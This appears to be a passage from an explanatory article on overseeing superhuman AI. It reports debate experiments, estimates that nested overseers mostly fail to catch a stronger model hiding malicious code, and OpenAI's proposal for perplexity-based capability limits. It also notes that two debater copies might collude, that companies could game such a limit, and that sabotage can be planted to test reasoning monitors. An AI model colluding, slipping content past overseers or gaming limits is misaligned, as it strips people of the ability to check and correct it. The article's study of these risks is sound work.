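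Experiments with debate have had some success. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. However, the judges needed help only because they hadn't read the stories, which they were capable of understanding.

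In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues gave AIs Elo ratings, as in chess, for four games in which one system tries to get something past another. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. When the final system was rated 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which included hiding malicious code. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would score about 91%. All four estimates fell further as the gap grew.

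These are estimates from small games, and other methods might do better. But the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to control a superintelligence by debate alone, since the gap could be far larger than 400 points. Debate also requires at least one debater to have an incentive to expose the other's lies, and two copies of the same model might cooperate instead.

### A limit on the gap

If people become worse at judging machines as the gap in ability grows, developers could agree to limit that gap. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed this on November 30, 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman warned that even a system designed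 to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September for safety reasons. It said common rules were needed partly because of what a company loses by pausing alone.

The proposal uses Pachocki's yardstick, perplexity, which is a way of stating how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, you take the probability *p* that the model gave to each word-piece that actually came next, average the logarithms, and reverse the sign to get the loss, *L*:

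perplexity = e^*L*, where *L* = −average of ln *p*

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. If OpenAI's published losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for the model behind the original ChatGPT to about 2.1 for the one that began to solve major mathematical problems.

OpenAI defends perplexity partly on the grounds that it still distinguishes between the best models, which is a real advantage over ordinary tests. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, because the model got nearly everything right.

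A given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular distance above human ability, though. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next word-piece, so by this measure machines overtook us years before they could do useful research.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Thezvi notes that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides up text, and that perplexity covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". When Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on December 4, he offered to work with OpenAI on a shared measure but, like Thezvi, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that it is easy to game, and thought that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay under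 the limit and still increase the gap, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests.

Altman and Brockman partly address this by calling for other evaluations alongside perplexity. They also want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which is more relevant to human judgment than a text-prediction score. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* quotes Pachocki as wanting "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring before anyone crosses the limit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

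Developers would then have to judge whether the new monitor worked. They could plant some sabotage and count how often the monitor caught it, but they could plant only the kinds they had thought of or their machines had generated.
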